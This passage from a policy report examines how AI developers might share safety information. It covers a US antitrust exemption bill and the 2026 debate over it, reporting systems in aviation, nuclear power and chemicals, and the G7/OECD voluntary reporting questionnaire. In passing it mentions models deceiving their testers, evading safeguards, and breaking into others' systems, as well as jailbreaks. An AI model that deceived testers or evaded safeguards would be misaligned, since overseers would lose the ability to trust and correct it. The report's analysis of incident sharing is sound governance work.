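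The bill excludes price-fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information from its exemption for sharing, but leaves a gap by not repeating this exclusion for agreed delays. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, lists price-fixing and boycotts as illegal without mentioning this difference. A pause meant to raise prices would still fail the test of exclusive purpose. A pause with a real safety reason that also benefits the companies financially is a harder case. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the pause if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if it could show that the pause would probably increase overall risk.

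Latta offered an earlier version in June, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have required companies planning a delay to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, and either agency could have denied them the exemption by determining that they were acting in bad faith. The July bill drops the FTC's role and leaves the courts to decide whether companies acted in good faith. It also explicitly protects agreements to delay, while the June version protected only exchanges of information for coordinating a delay.

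### The argument in autumn 2026

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Because he made the two requests together, opponents mostly responded to the call for slower development.

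On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Google had publicly supported the Banks–Schiff bill in July, so the companies were not united. But Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because companies can probably already discuss most safety problems lawfully, while an agreement to slow down is much harder to defend.

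The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He called the combination "moat-digging". He argued that new rules make it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market, and an exemption then lets the established companies coordinate behind that barrier. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. This is a serious objection to a joint slowdown, but a much weaker one to sharing a warning about a jailbreak, especially if small developers can receive the warning too.

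Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and that the president would set policy. Koenig (2026) nonetheless attributed the phrase to the administration in an October headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then, Koenig wrote, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Two Republican senators also rejected the idea on 15 September. Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly, and Josh Hawley refused to let a few powerful companies "collude together", according to a Politico item reproduced in Mark's (2026) *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*. Hawley repeated the refusal two weeks later. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he proposed making companies liable when they design AI agents recklessly.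 Liability would give developers a stronger reason to prevent harm, but it could also make them more reluctant to disclose failures.

Antitrust officials were more open to sharing. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

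The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its specialists the harder question about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

Guidance would probably be enough for the first example in the table. It would help less with an agreed delay, because private plaintiffs could still sue under antitrust law for three times their losses. Mondaq notes that courts may find an agency's statement persuasive, but it would not bind them.

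### What became of the bill

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress nearly always passes this bill, so the exemption had a better chance there than in a separate bill. But the Senate had failed to open debate on the defence bill in July, by a vote of 50 to 46, with Democrats objecting to military action in Iran and to the bill's overall funding.

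The exemption had not become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still settling the defence bill's final contents. Much of the public argument about the bill's technology provisions had moved on to chip exports. If the exemption fails this year, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Whitesides now co-chairs a new cross-party House group that plans to help write AI laws.

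### Whether legal fear has kept companies quiet

There is some evidence that antitrust concerns have discouraged cooperation. Besides Meserole's testimony, Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers discourage them from working with competitors. People who helped shape the Banks–Schiff bill wrote the article, so it is not a neutral source, but the lawyers' caution is understandable. In late 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant, but not* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division declined to discuss joint work against distillation but said that the division monitored such things in AI.

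The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks and shared information to detect distillation despite their fear of antitrust liability, but that fear seems to have prevented a joint response. If several developers agreed to refuse the same customer, they could be accused of organising a boycott. Even under the bill's sharing exemption, each would have to decide separately whom to block. A joint limit on use might qualify under the second exemption, once the developers had notified the Justice Department.

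The companies also did little to find out what the law allowed. Woodward said in September that no frontier developer had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration. These reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, but Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of distillation in February, so there was time to ask about that issue.

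When the 2015 Act first lapsed, for about six weeks in autumn 2025, companies lost its protection, but the effect on actual sharing appears to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. By then, companies had ten years of practice and good reason to expect a renewal, so the lapse is weak evidence of whether they would have started sharing without the Act.

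An exemption would help most where antitrust risk is the main thing keeping a company from sharing. In the earlier two-developer example, each company gained 5 when the other shared and lost 6 when it shared, including 4 from the risk of lawsuits. If antitrust accounts for 3 of that 4, an exemption halves the total loss to 3, and developers who are patient enough can keep sharing. If antitrust accounts for only 1, the loss falls to 5 and sharing still brings no net gain.

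Antitrust may well be most of the legal risk in sharing a jailbreak or a list of suspicious accounts. But when a company's model has broken into someone else's systems, lawsuits from the victims are probably a greater risk to the company, and the Banks–Schiff bill would not protect it from them.

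## How aviation, nuclear power and chemicals got competitors to report

After disasters, three older industries built systems for reporting on themselves. US aviation workers can report their own mistakes to NASA, with limited protection from punishment. Nuclear utilities send inspectors into one another's plants and keep the results confidential. Chemical manufacturers adopted a common code of practice, but for years each company graded its own compliance.

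AI proposals borrow mainly from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation as an example of confidential reporting, and the draft Shared AI Findings Exchange is modeled on it. The nuclear and chemical systems are more like the Frontier Model Forum, because their members are companies too.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, investigators found that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. United had told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other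 airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. But pilots who used it were admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to a statement in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. In April 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the FAA's place. The FAA still provides funding and grants legal protection, but NASA handles the reports.

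NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the terms of that protection, which is a limited safe harbor. The FAA may still find that a person broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the person's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years
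- the person sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so an employer can still discipline a pilot and a passenger can still sue. But pilots have a reason to report, because one who has already filed keeps their certificate if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, such as from a controller.

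Each report arrives with the sender's name and address on a detachable strip. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a de-identified alert to an organisation that can fix the problem. They combine reports about the same event into one record and choose some for full analysis, which may include phoning the sender to clear up details. They then remove everything that could identify the sender and return the strip as proof of filing. After a final check the record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

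NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. But in 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, but most may never appear in the public database. An older InvestigateWest article said that staff fully processed only 20 per cent of reports, and the system's director at the time said its funding had been flat since 1997.

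These numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure safety. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a separate programme for charter operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests the drop could reflect safer flying, the end of winter weather, or fewer people making the effort to report. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its system has prevented, but credits it with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

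Aviation partly avoids the problem of getting competitors to share, because pilots can choose to report without their airline having to decide whether to disclose anything. Pilots benefit personally from reporting, and pilots at other airlines can then read the lesson without learning which company it came from.

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 hurt every US company that ran a reactor, including those that had done nothing wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes these companies using political scientist Joseph Rees's phrase "hostages of each other". Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory body with authority to press any member to change.

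INPO monitors operating data from its members' plants and periodically sends inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, so it does not rely on members to report their own problems. The companies help write the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and reports its findings to the company's chief executive. If the company does not act, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, which can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown. Some members resisted during the first five years, until a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority.

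The public doesn't see INPO's reports, which lets inspectors be blunt. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to private criticism and the personal involvement of chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face peers whose companies would suffer if that plant had an accident.

But the confidentiality has exceptions, which give INPO much of its power. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the utilities it covers, requires them to be INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for US nuclear plants, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). A utility that left INPO would therefore struggle to insure its reactors.

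The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also has access to the evaluations. INPO has no legal authority over utilities, as *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) points out in a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, but the NRC can shut a plant. Trout describes a case in which INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

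That separation may be weakening. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair has defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process far more intrusive than the NRC's. But if utilities accept that intrusion partly because they fear the regulator, a less active regulator could weaken INPO too.

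US reactors have become much more reliable since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A year after the accident, they ran about 60 per cent of the time. In the three years to 2010, their capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum possible) was above 90 per cent. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled the effect of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so members have a financial reason to follow its advice.

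INPO's effect on plant safety is harder to measure. Every US utility with a reactor belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. According to Camacho, the country has not had a nuclear accident since, but serious accidents are so rare that this would be weak evidence even if regulation had not changed.

New companies are less willing to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small reactors. Many of these start-ups have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the reliability gains that persuade older members to accept the inspections.

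### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The US chemical industry also had a reputation problem. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a well-run company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

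In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

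King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used emissions reports that federal law requires from factories, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and compared the prediction with its actual emissions. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

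Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 units a year for companies and 0.021 for individual plants, where one unit is one standard deviation from expected emissions. Both gaps were statistically significant. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. Neither test showed any sign that membership helped.

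A second comparison used total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association could have cited a large improvement that its programme had not caused.

Large and well-known companies, which had reputations to protect, were more likely to join the programme, but so were companies that polluted more than others making similar products. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide poor performance, since a careless company could look much like a careful one. They acknowledge that members may instead have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

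Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more directly for differences between members and non-members. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 using instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that influence whether a company joins but do not otherwise affect its pollution. Members' plants produced 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

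The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered such criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 Responsible Care required every member to be certified by an outside auditor. King and Lenox had hoped that such a change would let the programme achieve its promise.

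*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the introduction of third-party certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company follows the required procedures even if its pollution doesn't fall.

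The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still publishes encouraging figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. Like the industry-wide total in the 1990s, these figures do not show what happened at companies outside the programme.

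### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Four conditions seem to have mattered in these industries: a shared reputation, an independent custodian, limited immunity and a credible penalty. Aviation relies on its custodian and on immunity. INPO combines a shared reputation with penalties. Responsible Care began with little more than a shared reputation, which was enough to get companies to join but not to make them improve faster. Three cases cannot prove that any condition is essential, but they suggest what to look for in a platform for AI developers.

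Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that AI developers' reputations also depend on one another, because a catastrophe caused by one could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Having only a few large developers helps, since each has a lot to lose and can easily see whether the others are taking part.

But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between utilities. An AI developer, by contrast, may gain customers when a rival gets into trouble. The export controls that followed the Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, applied only to Anthropic's models, so rivals had little reason to feel they shared a reputation.

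Companies may also ignore a shared risk until something goes wrong. A 1975 change in US law made reactor owners help pay for one another's major accidents, but the owners created no effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. Recruiting AI developers is harder still because new ones can appear quickly and, like the reactor start-ups, may see little benefit in joining.

As an independent custodian of incident reports, NASA could promise confidentiality because it neither punished pilots nor competed with airlines. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, answers to its members. *Beyond Training* (2026), a work on governing AI systems in use, argues for separating operators, regulators and investigators, because otherwise companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

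De-identification is much harder with so few companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends sorting reports into categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. If six developers each reported four incidents a year and the custodian used eight categories, each category would average only three reports, few enough for rivals to guess the sources. Broader categories would hide the source better but also remove details that other developers need to fix the problem.

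The custodian would also have to work faster than NASA does. Five working days may be soon enough for a report about a faded taxiway marking, but a jailbreak can spread online in hours. Destroying the original report protects the sender, but then nobody can consult it if the same failure later appears in a more capable model. An AI custodian might need to keep technical records for longer, which would make a leak more damaging and companies more reluctant to contribute.

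Limited immunity from penalties is useful only to someone who expects to face them. Pilots can lose their certificates for breaking the detailed rules they work under. AI developers have fewer such rules, and a waiver like the FAA's would not protect them from lawsuits by people their models had harmed.

The FAA's conditions would also need rewriting for companies. A pilot can easily go five years without an enforcement finding, but a developer with thousands of employees could lose its protection for that long because of one team's mistake. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent fits a pilot who misreads a chart, but it is harder to apply to a developer that deliberately releases a model after ambiguous safety tests without expecting harm.

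Immunity doesn't protect trade secrets either. A pilot's account of a misread chart rarely contains any, but an explanation of why a model evaded its safeguards may reveal how the developer trained it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive information to a government that can keep it secure. Protecting individual engineers who report, as aviation protects pilots, would let them report incidents their company is reluctant to disclose, but they might reveal its trade secrets in doing so.

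INPO's members face a credible penalty. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The Forum has disclosed no comparable threat. Antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to punish one another, which is one reason King and Lenox recommend leaving penalties to well-informed outsiders.

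Insurance would give an AI platform less leverage than it gives INPO. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion and thinks the largest technology companies could pay that much themselves. Those companies could refuse an insurer's conditions and go without cover. Trout therefore proposes that governments require insurance against catastrophic AI risks, ideally from a mutual insurer like NEIL. The developers would own the insurer and have a direct financial interest in one another's safety.

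Peer inspection would be difficult for AI companies as well. An engineer who inspects another utility's nuclear plant learns little that would help take its customers, but an engineer who inspects a rival AI developer might learn how to build a better model. The inspectors would probably have to come from outside the industry, where fewer people know how the newest models work.

Any inspector would also need something to measure. INPO can count emergency shutdowns, and King and Lenox could weight emissions by toxicity, but Bommasani and colleagues say that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Developers also replace models so often that a grade could be out of date within months. A company's procedures change more slowly and would be easier to grade, but Responsible Care graded procedures and its members still lagged behind other companies.

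A platform could start with a narrower measure, such as how long developers take to fix jailbreaks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published. An outsider could check the time a developer reports by trying the jailbreak again.

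## Governments' voluntary questionnaires on safety practices

Governments can also ask developers to describe their safety practices publicly, without legally requiring an answer. The UK government did so once, before a summit in November 2023. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has had a standing questionnaire since February 2025. Both requests were for descriptions of practices, not incident reports.

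### The UK request of 2023

In autumn 2023, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit on AI safety that the UK was hosting. The government listed nine areas for them to cover, including how they managed risk as their models became more capable, how they tested models for dangers, and what they reported to governments and users.

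The request went to seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except Inflection had published their safety policies by 27 October, the week before the summit, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). At least six in seven is a very high response rate for a voluntary request.

The answers varied much more in quality. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a review posted on the eve of the summit, rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies best, DeepMind's much worse and Meta's far worse. The review also called on governments to halt progress in computer chips, so it applied a stricter standard than most readers would. But the nine headings let any reader see where one company had a policy and another had only good intentions.

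The fixed date probably helped a lot. The government wanted to use the policies to inform the summit's discussions, so a late answer would not have served that purpose. With only seven companies on the list, a refusal would also have been easy to notice. But a summit provides a deadline only once. In the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, ministers described the answers as the start of a conversation for the country's AI Safety Institute to continue.

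### How the G7 built a standing questionnaire

The G7's questionnaire came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began at the group's May 2023 summit in Japan. That December, ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct that recommends 11 actions to developers of advanced AI. In March 2024 they committed to finding a way to monitor whether companies followed it, and the OECD took on the job. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest outside study of the questionnaire, recounts this history.

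Companies helped shape the form. The OECD tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. A task force of 17 organisations also advised on it, though fewer than half submitted a report in the first round.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections.

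| Section | Questions | Example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Do you use incident reports, including other organisations', to find risks? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Do you have a programme to detect insider threats? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Do you say where your training data came from? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you share information about incidents, and do you do so publicly? |
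| Content authentication | 2 | How can users tell that they are dealing with an AI system? |
| Research and investment | 4 | What research are you doing to reduce social or environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support education in digital skills? |

Organisations had to answer every question and report again at least once every 12 months. In return, the OECD displayed their names and logos on its website, with a warning that this was not an endorsement. OECD staff checked that each organisation was based in an eligible country, had answered every question and had provided working links, but not whether its answers were true. The OECD could ask for private evidence. It could also delist an organisation that had given false information or acted against its own answers, but since nobody routinely checked the answers, someone would first have had to discover the problem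 another way.

Most of the answers again came in around a deadline. The OECD asked for first reports by 15 April 2025. Of the 25 it received that year, 19 are dated 23 April or earlier, and the other six came in over the remaining eight months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports are timed nine minutes apart on the evening of the deadline.

### Three answers to one question

One question in the governance section was whether and how a company shares information about AI incidents with others "as appropriate", and whether it reports them publicly. The answers below come from OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and the reports Anthropic and Google submitted the same week.

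| Developer | How it says it shares information about incidents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directly with customers, partners or researchers; with regulators where the law requires it; in public posts about incidents with a broader impact; through voluntary initiatives |
| Anthropic | As described in a section of its own Transparency Hub; through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement |
| Google | On its Keyword blog, with one example; on its Google Cloud Service Health page |

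The form makes it easy to see which channels each company mentioned. Anthropic named the Forum's exchange in its answer to this question, and Google named it in its answer to the previous one. OpenAI, also a member, referred only to unnamed groups and initiatives in both answers.

But none of the three companies explained what it counts as an incident. Google's service page reports disruptions to its cloud products, which have little in common with a model deceiving its testers. No company gave a number of incidents, a time limit for disclosing them or a rule for choosing which to publish. OpenAI said only that it balances transparency against security and confidentiality. A developer that disclosed one of its ten serious incidents in a year could truthfully have given any of these answers, and so could a developer that disclosed its only incident.

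Those details were missing partly because the question did not call for them. More specific questions got somewhat better answers. In response to a question about insider threats, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each said they had a dedicated team. Microsoft also said that when an outsider reports a vulnerability, the relevant product team fixes it and the company's security response centre verifies the fix, with help from the person who reported it where feasible. This applies only to reports that meet Microsoft's "triage bar", which the answer does not define.

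The reports also differ in length. Bogen and colleagues counted 60 pages in Microsoft's, 30 in OpenAI's, 28 in Google's and 10 in Anthropic's. Anthropic's is short because most of its answers direct the reader to the company's Transparency Hub. The hub may contain more detail than a rival's long answer, but Anthropic can update it at any time, so someone who follows a link from the 2025 report may find a different answer from the one the company gave that April.

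### What reviewers made of the first round

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), summarised the first 20 submissions. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of testing their systems, including adversarial testing and tools that use AI to examine a model's behaviour. Larger technology firms tended to report more advanced practices, especially for risks that could affect society widely. The companies were describing their own practices, so this difference may only reflect larger firms having more staff to write the submissions. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted how often companies cited EU legislation as an influence on their practices, and attributed the wide variation in their answers partly to the unstructured form.

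Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies and four American ones. The interviewees had varied reasons for taking part, and they objected when the researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

Both studies covered only organisations that had chosen to report. Bogen and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, used a wider range of sources: 24 submissions, 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and interviews with the framework's designers, civil society groups and companies. Researchers were the largest group of survey respondents, so the survey is better evidence of how specialists regard the framework than of what changed inside companies.

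Bogen and colleagues found that organisations differed in what they described. Thirteen wrote about the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight answered mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), while the rest took a mixed or other approach. About a third relied heavily on links, and about a third referred readers to earlier answers.

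In their reports, companies rarely separated practices already in place from plans and pilots. They described their testing programmes but seldom included results, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes worked. On privacy, they tended to say that they had a policy but not how it kept personal details out of a model's answers.

Smaller organisations often answered more directly, because they had fewer existing documents to link to. The developers of the most widely used models had far more to report and faced more public scrutiny, yet some gave less detail and relied on documents they had already published. These companies also have more to lose from a carelessly worded answer. If that is why they gave less detail, adding more open questions would mostly produce more carefully worded answers.

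### The second version

The OECD launched a revised form on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Microsoft belonged to the informal task force that developed it, according to IT Brief Australia. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and the form marks which questions suit each role. Many questions now have boxes to tick, followed by space to explain. Bogen and colleagues had recommended both changes.

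The questions about incidents are better in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. An organisation states whether it can receive reports of risks and incidents from outsiders, share its own with them, or both. It then marks whether regulators, industry partners, users, researchers, the public and other listed groups have access always or only in some cases. It also has to describe how it decides who gets access and what type of information it shares. A reader could use these answers to find every developer that shares with other companies but not with academics, which was almost impossible with the 2025 reports.

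However, these questions do not require developers to report how many incidents they had or how long they took to disclose them. A ticked box can also omit exceptions to a developer's normal practice. In the section on security during testing, for example, a developer can tick "network isolation from external access" even if one badly configured test environment is connected to the internet.

Some checkbox answers describe a company's legal position more than its safeguards. To explain how it promotes lawful use of training data, a developer can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of that data, or that it consults an intellectual property lawyer. The first is a legal argument about copyright that many authors would dispute, and the second is true of almost every large company. A form that developers help write is more likely to suit their circumstances, but it may also include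 answers they find easy to give.

Verification has not improved. The OECD now warns on the website that it does not review or verify the content of reports before publishing them, and it tells organisations to leave out anything confidential or proprietary.

### Who reports now

By 30 November 2026 the second round had produced 35 reports, up from 25 in the first. Sixteen organisations took part in both rounds, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined for the first time. Most of the other newcomers are small or specialised firms, but they include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

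Several important developers are missing. Meta, SpaceXAI and the French company Mistral have never reported, and Amazon reported in 2025 but not in 2026. No Chinese developer has taken part. The first round was open only to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, which appears to rule out companies based in China.

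Amazon and Mistral had both promised to report. When the second version launched, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, but only about 21 of them had a report on the website six months later. A larger share followed through in the first round. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* listed ten companies that had pledged. Nine had reported by 22 April 2025, a week after the deadline, and Amazon followed in October. Those ten were large companies with staff to do the work, while many on the second list were start-ups. Some on the second list may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

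Participation also seems to depend on which government holds the G7 presidency. The process began under Japan's presidency, and nine of the first 25 reports came from Japanese organisations and none from French ones. France held the presidency when the OECD launched the second version in Paris, and ten reports then came from France, more than from any other country. Host governments may be good at persuading companies in their own countries, but that does little to bring in reluctant American developers.

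Meta's record suggests that an open invitation is easier to ignore than a request by name. Meta answered the UK in 2023, when it was one of seven companies on a list and a summit was only days away. It has not answered the OECD, which invites organisations of every kind and has no fixed list of companies that ought to reply. Meta may have had other reasons for not answering, such as a change in its attitude to regulation. Without such a list, nobody can calculate a meaningful response rate for the OECD framework as a whole.

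### Whether the answers are worth having

A common form can save work for both companies and governments. A developer that operates in many countries may have to explain its practices to each government, and the OECD aligned its questions with several other frameworks so that companies could reuse their answers. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Cohere's Sara Hooker wished policymakers luck reconciling what companies had submitted under an earlier set of voluntary commitments. She said the interesting thing about the Hiroshima framework was that it standardised some of the questions, MLex reported.

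It can also spread good practice. A telecommunications company that has never tested an AI system for security flaws can read how Microsoft does it, and a business choosing between two suppliers can ask one why it lacks a safeguard that the other describes. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* suggests that the reports could eventually form a shared body of evidence. These benefits are still mostly hoped for, and about half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

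The most plausible benefit is to the companies that complete the questionnaires, whether or not anyone reads their reports. To complete the form, a company's security, legal and product teams have to agree on who is responsible for what, and they may find responsibilities that nobody has been assigned. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that participants found the process useful for building skills and coordinating internally. The participants had volunteered, so they were likely to speak well of it, but the claim is believable, particularly for companies that had never written down their practices.

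The main objection is that, as with Responsible Care, a company's unverified description of its own procedures may have little to do with how well it performs. The framework gives every organisation that completes it the same recognition, so a careful developer gains little over a careless one that writes well. Participants' objections to scoring help to preserve this equal recognition, although outside researchers can score companies without their consent.

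The ban on confidential material limits the reports further. A company therefore loses little by publishing its report, which helps explain why fierce competitors are willing to take part, but rivals also gain little from reading it. Companies still have to share warnings about new jailbreaks through channels such as the Forum's exchange.

The framework therefore probably adds least for frontier developers, which already publish long documents about their models and in some cases now have legal duties to publish more. It may add much more for a firm of 40 people whose customers have no other account of how it uses AI. The OECD (2026) designed the second version particularly for small and medium-sized companies. That focus makes sense if the aim is to spread basic good practice, but it does less to reveal how the most powerful models could cause severe harm.

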